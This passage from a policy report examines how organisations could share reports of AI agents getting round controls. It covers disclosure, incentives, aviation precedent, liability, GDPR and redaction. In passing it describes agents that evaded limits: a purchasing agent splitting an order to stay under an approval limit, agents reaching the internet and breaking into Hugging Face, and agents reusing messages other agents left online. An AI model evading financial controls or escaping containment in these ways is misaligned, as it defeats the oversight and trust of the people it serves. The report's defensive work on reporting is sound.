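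If the manufacturer bought its ordering software from a vendor, a short embargo would let the vendor add a check on the total before the exchange published its advisory. For companies that wrote their own software, the embargo would only delay the warning. The exchange could warn these companies privately if it knew who they were.

### Coordinated disclosure for AI

In March 2025, Longpre and colleagues, a group of 34 experts in fields including machine learning, law and security, proposed a disclosure process for general-purpose AI. Stanford CRFM's summary of the proposal describes a standard flaw report for outside researchers to fill in. The report identifies the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policies the flaw violates. For a flaw in a model's outputs, it also gives statistics on how often the bad output appears. An equivalent report on the purchasing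 agent might record that the agent split the order in 7 of 20 repeated trials. That rate would help the developer much more than a single example.

Instructions for reproducing a flaw make a flaw report useful to a developer but also risky to circulate. RFC-0004's circumvention report does not require them, because it is meant for peers that need to protect themselves rather than repair the model. Longpre and colleagues propose sending flaw reports to a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would route them to affected parties in the supply chain, such as data providers and system developers. They also ask developers to accept anonymous reports and to promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Without such protection, some researchers report nothing or tell only one of the affected companies.

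An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024), covers what models can do rather than flaws in them. It draws on interviews with 66 experts and describes a clearinghouse for evidence of dangerous abilities, including helping non-experts make weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. "Finders", such as developers and outside testers, would report to a coordinator, preferably within the US government. The coordinator would pass important reports to "defenders", such as government agencies, AI companies and firms that screen DNA orders.

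Keeping a dangerous ability confidential is meant to give defenders as much time as possible before it becomes public. In one hypothetical case, a developer finds during training that a model can break into critical infrastructure. The US government and the developer use the model to find and repair weaknesses, so a rival country's similar model achieves little a year later. O'Brien and colleagues say this works only if malicious actors do not know about the ability or lack access to a model that has it. If an agent might act on its own, its developer must also be able to keep it under control. In OpenAI's tests this summer, the agents had already reached the internet, so keeping their abilities confidential would not have protected Hugging Face.

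Parts of both proposals now exist. According to the Frontier Model Forum's February progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum's agreement covers dangerous capabilities as well as flaws, and the Forum plans to share tools "too sensitive to release publicly". But in May it was still exploring how to share information with governments. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has built a system for reporting flaws. The White House group for sharing software vulnerabilities resembles the defensive half of O'Brien and colleagues' cyber example. None of these is a coordinator that receives reports from any finder and forwards them to everyone who could act.

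### When many systems share a flaw

Coordinated disclosure is simplest when a single vendor can patch the flaw. Longpre and colleagues point out that flaws in AI models often transfer to similar models. Companies also build those models into products without the public's knowledge, so nobody may have a full list of the organisations that need a report.

An embargo is hard to run when several developers have to repair the same flaw. They will finish at different times, and the first to publish a fix may expose the others. The coordinator also has to tell more people in advance, which makes a leak more likely. If the coordinator waits for the slowest developer, those already under attack go without help. Repairing one model may not be enough, as with the split orders in Advisory 14, which involved two developers' models.

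A coordinator could set the publication date in advance. Before that date, it would inform the organisations that can protect many others at once, such as model developers, cloud providers and makers of widely used ordering software. On the date, it would publish the category and mitigation even if some fixes were unfinished, but keep the instructions for reproducing the flaw private. This follows Swire's reasoning that disclosure helps defenders more when many third parties must act and there is no way to inform only the friendly ones.

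### Agents as readers

An AI agent with internet access could read a published report and use the technique in it. This is plausible because AISI's and OpenAI's agents used messages this summer that other agents had left online, but nothing in the public accounts suggests that any of them learned a technique from a circumvention report. Developers could also end up training later models on published reports, though it is even less clear how much difference that would make. An agent capable enough to find a technique on its own gains little from reading about it.

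Such weak evidence justifies some easy precautions, but not withholding the category and mitigation from people who need them. A publisher can keep instructions for reproducing a flaw off the open web, as a GREEN label already requires. A hospital can store detailed reports where its purchasing agent cannot read them. The hospital could also measure the danger by giving the agent the same purchasing task in a test system, with and without the manufacturer's report, and comparing how often the agent splits the order.

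FIRST's definitions refer to individuals, organisations and communities, but not to AI systems. If an analyst pastes a RED report into an AI assistant that another company hosts, the analyst has arguably disclosed it to that company. An exchange should state which AI systems may process its reports and whether those systems may store the reports.

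## Why organisations share or withhold reports

Handling rules make reports safer to publish, but an organisation may still withhold them because it pays for the investigation and bears the risk of a leak, while others get most of the benefit. Economists call this a collective-action problem because every organisation would be better off if all of them contributed, but each does better by leaving the work to the others.

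### A pool of 20 members

Suppose a pool has 20 members, and each has one report it could publish. A member that publishes loses 5 units, an arbitrary measure that covers staff time, legal advice and risk to its reputation. The report is worth 1 unit to each of the other 19 members, because they can learn of the problem without first suffering a loss from it. The others therefore gain 19 in total, while the publisher loses 5 and gains nothing, because it already knows what the report contains. These numbers are only illustrative.

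If all 20 members publish, each receives 19 and loses 5, for a net gain of 14. A member that withholds while the others publish keeps all 19, and a member that publishes alone loses 5. Withholding leaves a member 5 better off whatever the others do, so in a single round self-interested members publish nothing and gain nothing.

The pool can change this by giving reports only to members that contribute. The table shows what one member gains or loses under each rule.

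| Access rule | The member's choice | No other member publishes | All 19 others publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to all members | Publish | −5 | 14 |
| | Withhold | 0 | 19 |
| Contributors only | Publish | −5 | 14 |
| | Withhold | 0 | 0 |

Under the contributors-only rule, a member that expects the others to publish gains 14 by contributing and nothing by withholding its reports. But a member gains only if at least six others contribute, so a pool that everyone expects to be empty will stay empty. To get a pool started, a few founders could commit in advance to contributing, or a funder could pay for the first reports.

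Repeated dealings can have a similar effect without a formal rule. Suppose members exchange reports every month and permanently cut off anyone who withholds. A member that withholds gains 19 once and nothing afterwards, while one that keeps publishing gains 14 every month. Publishing is then the better choice if the pool's chance of surviving to the next month is above 5/19, or about 26%. This works only if the others notice the withholding, which is difficult because a silent member may have found nothing to report.

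### What the calculation leaves out

Once access depends on contributing, members have a reason to send token reports. If the effort of writing a worthless report counts as a loss of 1, a member that sends one has a net gain of 18, instead of 14 for a useful report. If all 20 members do this, each loses 1 and nobody learns anything.

Most cheating would probably be less blatant. The manufacturer could honestly report that its agent split an order, but not investigate whether the model or the ordering software was responsible. Investigating might take dozens of trials with several models, and the results would mainly help others, because the manufacturer has already changed its own approval limit. An exchange could run the trials itself and charge the cost to all members, so the manufacturer would only have to report what happened.

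Members also differ in how much they risk. Suppose a large AI developer has a report worth 3 to each of the other 19 members, or 57 in total, because they all use its model. Publishing costs the developer 25, since it could face lawsuits and lose customers. If it joins, it receives reports worth 19 from the others and loses 6 overall, so it stays out, even though sharing its report would have brought the group a net gain of 32. Contributors-only access therefore fails to attract the member whose report is worth the most to the others. Legal protection that reduced the developer's cost from 25 to 15 would give it a gain of 4 and a reason to join.

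A rule that members must contribute reports to receive them also shuts out organisations that have nothing to report. A hospital whose purchasing agent has never misbehaved may need the warning about split orders more than anyone, and sending it one more copy takes almost no extra work. A pool could accept other contributions from the hospital, such as a record that it searched for incidents and found none.

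Finally, a report may help a competitor. If four of the 19 recipients are direct rivals, and the publisher loses 1 in business for each rival it helps, its cost rises from 5 to 9. But a warning that prevents a scandal at a rival can also protect the publisher, because customers may lose confidence in every company's agents when one company's agent causes a scandal.

### Two economic models

Economists studied these incentives when the US government was encouraging industries to set up ISACs. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two companies that can each spend money to reduce the chance of a security breach. Company *i* spends x_i, and its partner *j* shares a portion θ_j of what its own spending, x_j, has taught it. The company chooses its spending to minimise its expected total cost:

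P_i(x_i, θ_j x_j) × L_i + x_i

Here L_i is the loss from a breach and P_i is the probability of a breach. P_i falls as either company spends more, but each extra pound reduces it by less. Sharing costs nothing in this model, and neither company profits from the other's breach. Gordon and colleagues deliberately left out rivalry to find out whether anything else would discourage sharing.

Suppose two companies would each spend £100 on security if acting alone, and somebody could force each to share half of what it learns. In the simplest case, what one company learns from a pound of spending protects the other as well as a pound of the other's own spending. Each company then spends about £67 and gets the equivalent of £33 from its partner, so both are as secure as before at two-thirds of the cost.

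Under other assumptions, sharing can make a company either more or less secure. In one of the paper's examples, a company that receives its partner's information cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and the probability of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%. The company still comes out ahead because it saves more than the increase in its expected losses. Similarly, if costs fall for organisations that pool circumvention reports, that is not evidence that they control their agents better. A hospital, for example, might test its own agent less because it expects the pool to warn it.

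When the companies can choose how much to share, the only stable outcome is that neither shares anything. The two companies that would each spend 100 alone spend 67 each when both share. If company A stops sharing while company B continues, B goes back to spending 100. A still receives half of what B learns, so it needs to spend only 50. A saves money by withholding, even though sharing is free, because B then does more research that A can use. B has the same incentive to stop sharing.

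Gordon and colleagues propose a payment scheme to correct this. The exchange would charge each company for the other's actual breach losses and pay it a fixed subsidy equal to the losses the other would expect under the best possible arrangement. Each company would then take its partner's losses as seriously as its own, and on average the payments would cancel out. But the exchange would have to measure every loss and know how each member's spending affects its risk. The manufacturer would also have to accept a bill whenever the hospital's agent overspent, which is hard to imagine.

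*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reintroduces competition by modelling two companies that sell competing products. The companies first decide how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then set their prices. Sharing has a direct cost in this model because news of a company's breaches may leak and drive customers away, some of them to the competitor. It also has a benefit that the earlier model lacks, because customers have more confidence in a company when its competitor shares information with it.

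In this model, companies always share some information but never all of it. This follows almost directly from the assumption that the gains from a little sharing exceed the losses from leaks, while the losses from full sharing exceed the gains. Larger companies share more because they have more sales to gain from. Companies also share more when their products are close substitutes. When one company shares, demand for its competitor's product rises, so the competitor can charge more, which lets the first company charge more too. These higher prices matter more to both companies when their products are close substitutes, because price competition is then fiercer.

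These results depend on how customers react. If a competitor's sharing reduced customers' confidence instead of raising it, neither company would share anything. An insurer choosing between AI developers might take a developer's membership of an exchange as a sign of care, or might notice only the list of incidents. Gal-Or and Ghose also find that companies left to themselves share less than is best for society, so both models support some outside incentive.

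Neither paper tests its model against data, and a direct test would be difficult because researchers would need to know what companies had chosen not to report. AI developers' behaviour fits parts of both models. Six close competitors share through the Frontier Model Forum, as Gal-Or and Ghose's work would suggest for large rivals. But Constantin's *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (2026) notes that developers often disclosed this year's breakouts weeks or months late. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* adds that OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a software package registry. The institute partly blames unclear law and recommends stronger incentives for voluntary reports. Late disclosure may also reflect slow detection, so it does not prove withholding.

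### What a company risks by reporting

Much of the harm a report can do to the organisation that shares it comes from people outside the pool learning of it. Gordon and colleagues cite research by Campbell and others that found statistically significant falls in companies' market value after some breaches. Those breaches had become public, so a report should do much less harm if it stays confidential.

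Companies have had reason to doubt that the information they share will stay confidential. Gal-Or and Ghose describe how Next Generation Software Services, a British security company, broke off relations in January 2003 with CERT, a reporting centre sponsored by the US government. The company accused CERT of passing information about software flaws to third parties, including potential competitors. Around the same time, a hacker intercepted CERT documents about a serious flaw in a Sun Microsystems product and posted the details to a public mailing list.

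A report can also reveal an organisation's methods. To explain how it caught the split orders, the manufacturer has to describe how its accounts staff check invoices. An AI developer would have to disclose much more, such as how it tests unreleased models, which could help a competitor, and what its monitoring fails to detect, which could help an attacker.

Organisations may also withhold reports because they could be used in lawsuits. In US civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other (discovery). TinyFish, an AI company, points out in its newsletter that the evidence SAFE would require members to preserve is also what a claimant's lawyer would ask for. SAFE has no safe harbour, a legal protection that limits how others can use a report against the organisation that made it. Its draft states that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". TinyFish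 expects companies to respond rationally by saying as little as they can.

This objection is stronger for some material than for the rest. A US company that expects a lawsuit must already keep relevant evidence, so SAFE would add little risk after a serious break-in. It would add more risk where the company could otherwise have lawfully deleted its logs before anyone complained. A report to SAFE is also a new document, and its explanation of what went wrong and what the company should have done would be far more useful to a claimant than 17,000 lines of log.

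According to Axios, the alliance replies that security companies already share information about threats and will do so here too. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, saw "very little pushback" and found that people wanted to take part. There is some precedent, since financial firms had been running their sharing centre for 16 years when Congress gave companies broad legal protection in 2015. But Soriano was talking about people who were interested in the alliance, and the developers with the most to lose had not joined. Reporting to SAFE is also closer to admitting fault, because members are asked to report what their own agents did to somebody else, while security companies mostly share what attackers do.

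Near misses may be the hardest reports to obtain. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who expects them to be the most valuable because nobody publishes cases in which an agent tests a boundary and fails. A near miss has no victim, so usually nobody will sue over it, and reporting it is legally safer than reporting a break-in. Saying nothing is even safer, because no outsider knows that anything happened. If a company reports a near miss and later has a real incident, the earlier report will also be evidence that it knew of the danger.

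### How aviation earns its reports

TinyFish compares SAFE with the system it is modelled on, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, to show what SAFE lacks. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started the programme in April 1975, according to FAA's *AC 00-46F* (2021). Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can use the programme to report actual or potential safety problems. It has received more than a million reports, according to TinyFish.

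People send their reports to NASA rather than to the FAA. FAA's *ENR 1.14 Air Traffic Incidents* describes NASA as an independent third party that receives and analyses the reports. NASA does not license pilots and cannot fine them. Most of the analysts are active or retired pilots, or retired controllers and mechanics, so they understand the work that a report describes.

The form has a strip for the reporter's name and contact details. NASA uses it to ask follow-up questions and then returns it to the reporter. Under the FAA's *AC 00-46E*, the 2011 version of the programme's rules, NASA keeps no copy of the strip and deletes anything else that could identify the reporter or other people in the report. TinyFish says the system has never exposed a reporter's identity.

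The third element is limited immunity. A federal rule described in FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D* prohibits the FAA from using the reports for enforcement. The FAA may still learn of a violation in another way, for example from radar records. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program (ASRP) for UAS*, a page for drone operators, explains that even then it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if four conditions hold:

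1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person is unfit or unqualified to fly.
3. The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
4. The person can prove that they reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The FAA can still record that the person broke a rule. If a report concerns an accident or a crime, NASA forwards it to the responsible agency with the person's name attached, so a pilot cannot use the system to escape responsibility for a crash.

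Unlike the pool of 20, the waiver benefits a reporter even if nobody else ever sends a report. A pilot who has strayed into restricted airspace does not know whether the FAA has noticed, so filing a report is free insurance against a penalty.

### What carries over to AI companies

An independent receiver is the easiest part to copy. The Linux Foundation or a university could hold the reports, as long as it didn't depend for income on the companies the reports were about. Removing identities is harder for the companies that train the most advanced models, because there are so few of them. Ordinary deployers are numerous, like the hundreds of thousands of pilots in the US, so their reports could be truly anonymous.

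Immunity is the hardest to provide, because no single body could grant it. The FAA can promise not to fine a pilot because it imposes those fines itself. AI developers face several regulators in different countries, and much of their worry is about private lawsuits, which the FAA's waiver does not prevent either. Comparable protection for AI companies would need legislation. Such a law could, for instance, stop claimants from using a report in court but still let them obtain the underlying logs and use those to prove their case.

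The FAA's conditions would also need changes. The manufacturer's case would meet most of them, since the company did not intend its agent to split the order and nobody was hurt. The company found out on 17 March, so it would have until 27 March to report. An official might object that it should have noticed the orders when the agent placed them on 3 March, which would move the deadline to 13 March. The five-year condition makes sense for one pilot but not for a company that runs thousands of agents, because a single finding would remove its protection for all of them. A rule that excludes accidents would probably exclude the break-in at Hugging Face but cover the odd behaviour that OpenAI's staff noticed beforehand. That seems right, because other companies most need the early warnings, which are also the reports they get least often.

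Another difference is that pilots decide for themselves whether to tell NASA what they saw. In an AI company, an engineer may see a warning sign, but managers and lawyers decide whether anyone outside hears of it. A scheme that accepted reports from individual employees might have revealed what some OpenAI staff saw in May, though employees would need protection from their employer more than from a regulator.

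Constantin reports that members of President Trump's AI task force met on 12 November and discussed how banks, energy firms and other critical infrastructure providers could report attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. The vice chair also described progress on national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents, but the published account does not mention immunity for developers.

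### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

One US law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (CISA 2015, which is separate from the agency CISA), already protects some sharing. Congress passed it after companies had asked for a clear legal framework, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*. The Act allows but does not require companies to share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with each other and with the government for a cybersecurity purpose.

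Nobody can sue a company for sharing or receiving information if it follows the Act's rules. Companies also do not break antitrust law by exchanging such information or helping each other against a threat. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* also lists safeguards on disclosure, legal privilege and regulatory use. For example, a company that sends an indicator to the federal government keeps its right to hold related legal advice confidential, and regulators face limits on using the indicator against the company's lawful activities.

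The Act protects companies only from lawsuits over sharing information about an incident, not from lawsuits over causing one. If Hugging Face gives other companies a list of internet addresses that an intruder used, the owner of one of those addresses cannot sue Hugging Face for sharing it. But the Act would not protect OpenAI from a lawsuit over the break-in itself, which is the greater worry for a developer whose agents did the damage.

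Whether a circumvention report qualifies depends on the Act's definitions. A cybersecurity threat is an action, on or through an information system, that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its data. The definition does not require the action to come from a human attacker. An indicator is information necessary to describe or identify such a threat, including a method of defeating a security control, a vulnerability or the harm an incident caused.

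The Act clearly covers the break-in at Hugging Face and EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's assistant. It probably also covers the open internet connection in Irregular's test environment, since its definition of a vulnerability includes weaknesses in procedures as well as in software. It probably does not cover the split orders, because the approval limit protected the manufacturer's money rather than its computer systems, and the agent was allowed to place every order it placed. For similar reasons, it is doubtful that the Act covers a way of getting a model to give dangerous advice. Companies would therefore have the least protection when they share reports of the circumvention that differs most from hacking.

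A short description of a technique is easier to defend as "necessary" under the Act than a complete agent trace, most of which may be unrelated to the threat. The Act also requires companies to remove certain personal information before they share.

### Whether the Act is still in force

As of 8 December 2026, the Act was in force but due to expire on 11 December. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives introduced a spending bill on 8 December that would extend the Act to 19 March 2027. The Senate was still negotiating a larger package.

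Congress gave the Act ten years, and it lapsed on 30 September 2025. A law of 12 November revived it until 30 January 2026. It lapsed again for a few days before Congress renewed it on 3 February until the end of September. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains that this renewal was retroactive to the 2025 expiry. Another stopgap extended it to December. The Trump administration wants a multi-year renewal, and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reports that banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to last until 2035. Senator Rand Paul, the outgoing chair of the responsible committee, has been the main obstacle. He insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).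 Democrats take over the Senate next year, which may end the deadlock.

If the Act expired, companies could still legally share reports, but they would lose its protections for new ones. Information shared while the Act was in force would stay protected. Lawyers would probably have to review more reports before they went out, which is a serious problem when a warning is useful only for a few days. During the 2025 lapse, Cybersecurity Dive reported that officials and experts feared the government was receiving less information. These fears were not based on a published count of reports. A count from before, during and after the lapse would be good evidence of how much legal protection affects sharing.

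A new exchange for AI incidents should not depend on a law that Congress renews a few months at a time. Members could agree by contract to keep reports confidential and not to sue each other over honest mistakes in them. Such a contract would not bind regulators or victims outside the exchange, so it could replace only part of what the Act provides.

### Competition law

Competition law prohibits agreements between rivals that restrict competition. Rivals are allowed to exchange information, but if they learn each other's prices, costs or plans, they may be able to keep prices high without agreeing to. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise competition concerns. The 2015 Act went further and exempted such sharing, but it does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets,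 boycotts or the exchange of prices, customer lists or future competitive plans.

A report that describes split orders in general terms should be harmless under any of these rules. But the full agent trace contains prices and future needs, so competing manufacturers should not receive it, however useful it is for safety. This is another reason to show the trace only to an exchange's analysts.

Making joint decisions is legally riskier than sharing facts. If developers had warned each other about Irregular's test environment, they would probably have stayed within the law. If they had also agreed to stop using Irregular, the company might have complained of a boycott. An agreement to delay new models until everyone had repaired a flaw could count as a restriction on supply, even if safety was the real reason. Courts can consider the benefits of some agreements, but companies rarely want to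 be the test case. An exchange avoids most of this risk if it recommends a measure and lets each member decide independently whether to adopt it, as in Advisory 14. It also has to comply with the law wherever its members operate, because the US exemption does not apply in the European Union.

If an exchange's warnings became essential for running agents safely, large developers could use the contributors-only rule to keep out a new competitor that had no incidents to report. Gal-Or and Ghose's result, in which sharing helps rivals charge higher prices, gives authorities another reason to look closely at who controls an exchange. Open and objective membership conditions would reduce the danger, for example by letting a newcomer pay a modest fee until it had something to contribute.

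## Personal data and confidential information in reports

Privacy, like competition law, is a reason for a company to show its full agent trace only to an exchange's analysts. A trace can contain personal details of staff and customers, and the secrets of suppliers that don't know the exchange exists. Other organisations need almost none of this information to protect themselves, but an investigator checking a report may need a great deal of it.

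### What a trace exposes

Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish between the evidence an organisation should record, including the tokens an agent uses to log in, and the information a report should disclose. The table applies this distinction to the manufacturer's agent.

| Part of the trace | What it would expose | What the circumvention report needs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between user and agent | Who asked for the sensors, and that a named manager was away | The agent knew the full quantity before its first order |
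| Data the agent read | The supplier's contact person and discount terms | The agent had read the approval limit |
| Orders sent to the supplier | Parts, prices and delivery dates, which hint at production plans | Each order was below the limit and the total was above it |
| Login tokens | Access to the ordering system until somebody cancels them | Nothing |
| Record of who started the task | The head of production's account | Whether a person or the agent divided the order |
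| System names and exact times | Which company is reporting | Nothing |

The `description` field can hold everything in the right-hand column without a name, a price or a date. The other five required fields of the circumvention report (`technique_id`, `category`, `severity`, `affected_capabilities` and `recommended_mitigations`) need no personal or confidential information either. An incident notice needs more care, because `affected_systems` may name the supplier's account and `detected_at` gives the time to the minute. In a risk signal, `evidence_refs` could lead a reader to the trace.

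A trace from a hospital or an insurer would be more sensitive, since it could include medical records. An agent with memory may also carry one customer's details into another customer's task, so the trace of an incident can expose people who had nothing to do with it.

Business secrets need separate protection. EU law protects a trade secret only if its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so the manufacturer should have a confidentiality agreement with the exchange before it sends a trace. The discount terms may also be the supplier's secret, and the manufacturer may have promised not to show them to anyone.

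### EU data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. That includes the head of production's messages but not the price of a sensor. Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing office is in Ireland, so the GDPR applies to it.

To share personal data, the manufacturer needs one of the GDPR's six lawful bases. Consent is impractical, because employees can rarely refuse their employer freely and can withdraw consent later. Legitimate interests is a better candidate. The manufacturer would have to identify a genuine interest, such as stopping agents from evading financial controls, and show that it needs to share the data for that purpose. It could not show this for the name of the head of production, because the warning works just as well without it. The manufacturer would also have to check that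 the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. A public hospital generally cannot use this basis for its official tasks, and anyone who shares health data needs an exemption as well as a lawful basis.

Recital 49, in the GDPR's preamble, recognises network and information security as a legitimate interest where the processing of personal data is strictly necessary and proportionate. Its examples include preventing unauthorised access and stopping malicious code. A company could cite the recital to support sharing an intruder's internet addresses after a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. The recital fits the split orders badly because nobody attacked a network, so the manufacturer would have to show a legitimate interest without relying on it.

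The GDPR also requires members to share no more personal data than the purpose requires and to delete it once the purpose has ended. The deletion requirement conflicts with the append-only logs that RFC-0004 permits, so a federation that uses them should keep personal data out of its messages.

Responsibility depends on who the controller is, meaning whoever decides why and how to process the data. In a federation, each member is normally the controller of what it publishes and of what it stores from others. An exchange that decides which traces to compare and how long to keep them is also a controller, perhaps jointly with its members if they make those decisions together. An exchange that only analyses the manufacturer's trace on the manufacturer's instructions is a processor and needs a contract that sets out that role.

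Sending personal data outside the European Economic Area requires a further legal ground. This can be a European Commission decision that the destination protects data adequately, such as the 2023 decision covering US companies that join a certification scheme, the Data Privacy Framework. Otherwise the sender usually relies on standard contract terms and has to assess the receiving country's law. A central exchange might need to do this once, while a member of a federation might need to do it for every country where a peer runs a node.

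Two EU cybersecurity laws expressly allow organisations to share threat information. The NIS2 directive, which covers essential and important organisations in sectors such as energy, health and manufacturing, requires member states to ensure that these organisations can voluntarily exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities, techniques and near misses. Their suppliers can take part too, and the organisations must notify the authorities when they join a sharing arrangement. According to the preamble to NIS2, legitimate interests can justify processing personal data for this purpose. DORA, the regulation on digital resilience in finance, lets banks, insurers and other financial firms exchange similar information within trusted communities. Their arrangements must protect business secrets and comply with the GDPR and competition rules.

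Neither law overrides the GDPR, and both are about cyber threats. An insurer could use a DORA arrangement to warn banks that hidden instructions in emails can hijack an agent. The arrangement would less clearly cover a report about an agent that paid too many claims because customers argued well.

### When pseudonyms are enough

The manufacturer could replace the name of the head of production with "user 1" and keep the key to itself. Whether the trace would then still be personal data for the exchange depends largely on *EDPS v SRB*, a ruling of September 2025.

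The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español, replaced their names with codes, and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Some of the people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their data. *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), the court's press release on the case, reports its ruling that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people. But the duty to tell people who will receive their data is assessed from the controller's position at the time of collection, so the SRB should have told them about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The court also held that an opinion by its nature relates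 to the person who expresses it.

The case concerned the version of the law that applies to EU institutions, but regulators apply the same reasoning to the GDPR. The trace remains personal data for the manufacturer because the manufacturer holds the key. It should tell its employees in advance that an exchange may receive records of their work with agents. If the head of production wrote to the agent that the approving manager was never there when needed, that remark would be personal data about both people.

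The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, applied the ruling in draft guidelines it opened for consultation in July 2026. Under the draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), an independent recipient judges whether data is personal by whether it could identify people using any means it is reasonably likely to use. A processor must adopt the view of the controller it works for. An exchange that analyses the trace on the manufacturer's instructions must therefore treat it as personal data, even if the exchange does not know who "user 1" is.

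Passing the data on can change whether they are personal. If the sensor supplier is also a member of the exchange, it would recognise three orders of ten sensors and know whom it had dealt with. According to the EDPB, if the exchange is reasonably likely to pass the trace to a recipient that may be able to identify the person, the data are personal for that transfer and for the recipient, and indirectly for the exchange. A membership agreement that forbids members to identify anyone would help, but the EDPB does not treat a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal one. Depending on the circumstances, an organisation may also have to consider rogue employees and criminals, which is a serious concern for an exchange large enough to expect leaks.

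The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains the EDPB's three tests for whether data are anonymous. No unique combination of attributes should relate to one individual, nobody should be able to link a record to other data about the same person, and nobody should be able to deduce specific and meaningful personal information. Data that pass all three are safely anonymous, and data that fail any of them need further analysis. The manufacturer's pseudonymised trace could fail all three, because its combination of date, part and quantity is probably unique, the supplier's invoices match it, and a reader can deduce that the manager was absent that week.

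Anonymous data can also become identifiable over time. The EDPB recommends reassessing data periodically and, according to LexBlog (2026), expects AI, including agents, to make identifying people quicker and cheaper.

The legal definition of personal data had not changed by early December 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing the recipient's point of view into it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws, but national governments resisted. *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026) describes a September draft that left the general definition alone but stated that pseudonymised data are not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual. The governments announced their joint position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (Council of the EU, 2026). That position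 keeps the existing definition and adds an amendment on standards for pseudonymisation, according to *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White, 2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament is expected to settle its position in February and that negotiations between the institutions can begin only then. A pool that starts now has to work with the court's ruling and the EDPB's draft.

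### Redaction

Before a report leaves the organisation, redaction removes the names, addresses and other details that the editor recognises as sensitive. In *A SoK for SoCs*, Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026) surveyed 18 people who produce and share threat intelligence at five organisations. Seventeen named the exposure of private information as a problem, more than named any other problem, and 14 thought AI could help find and remove such information.

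The researchers tested this by inserting a fictional victim's details into published reports on real attacks and asking three language models what to remove. They used two instructions, one prioritising the victim's privacy and the other the report's usefulness. The four reports in the final test contained 92 identifying details, such as names and internal addresses, and ten phrases describing the victim's industry, size or region.

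| Model | Priority | Identifying details missed (of 92) | Other details removed needlessly | Descriptive phrases removed (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Privacy | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Privacy | 1 | 50 | 10 |
| GLM 5.2 | Privacy | 3 | 11 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Usefulness | 8 | 12 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | Usefulness | 10 | 21 | 3 |
| GLM 5.2 | Usefulness | 3 | 12 | 1 |

Four reports are a small sample, but the instruction clearly mattered. An exchange that uses a model for redaction should therefore tell it which details a report has to keep, and a person should check the result. Vasan and colleagues point out that a member could run an openly available model such as GLM 5.2 on its own machines, so no outside company would see the unredacted trace.

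The hardest part of the task was telling the attacker's details from the victim's, because a server name looks the same whoever owns it. With AI agents, the organisation reporting an incident may own the system that did the damage. OpenAI's server name would identify OpenAI, so an editor protecting the reporting organisation would remove it. But the name was also one of the clues that connected OpenAI to the break-in at Hugging Face, and other victims would need it to search their own logs.

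Consistent pseudonyms preserve more information than deleting names does. If "supplier A" appears in all three orders, a reader can see that the same company received them. Replacing clock times with "0, 8 and 19 minutes" would show how quickly the agent ordered without giving the date. But the more of this information the manufacturer keeps, the more easily the real supplier can recognise the case.

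### Hashes and private matching

Nobody can reverse a hash to recover the original data, so two members can compare hashes of a suspicious file without showing each other the file. But if the original value is guessable, anyone can hash every possibility and see which one matches. The older internet address format, IPv4, has about 4.3 billion addresses, and a graphics card that computes a billion hashes a second could try them all in under five seconds.

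The same problem could affect AEGIS attestations, which include a hash of the member's rules. Suppose the manufacturer uses its software vendor's standard rules and has changed only the spending limit. If the hash covers nothing else, a competitor with the same software could hash the rules with every whole-pound limit up to £100,000 until one matched, and learn that the manufacturer's limit is £5,000. Adding a long random value before hashing prevents this, but two members who add different values can no longer compare their hashes. If all members add the same secret value, they can compare hashes, but any member can still guess another's limit, and so can outsiders if the value leaks.

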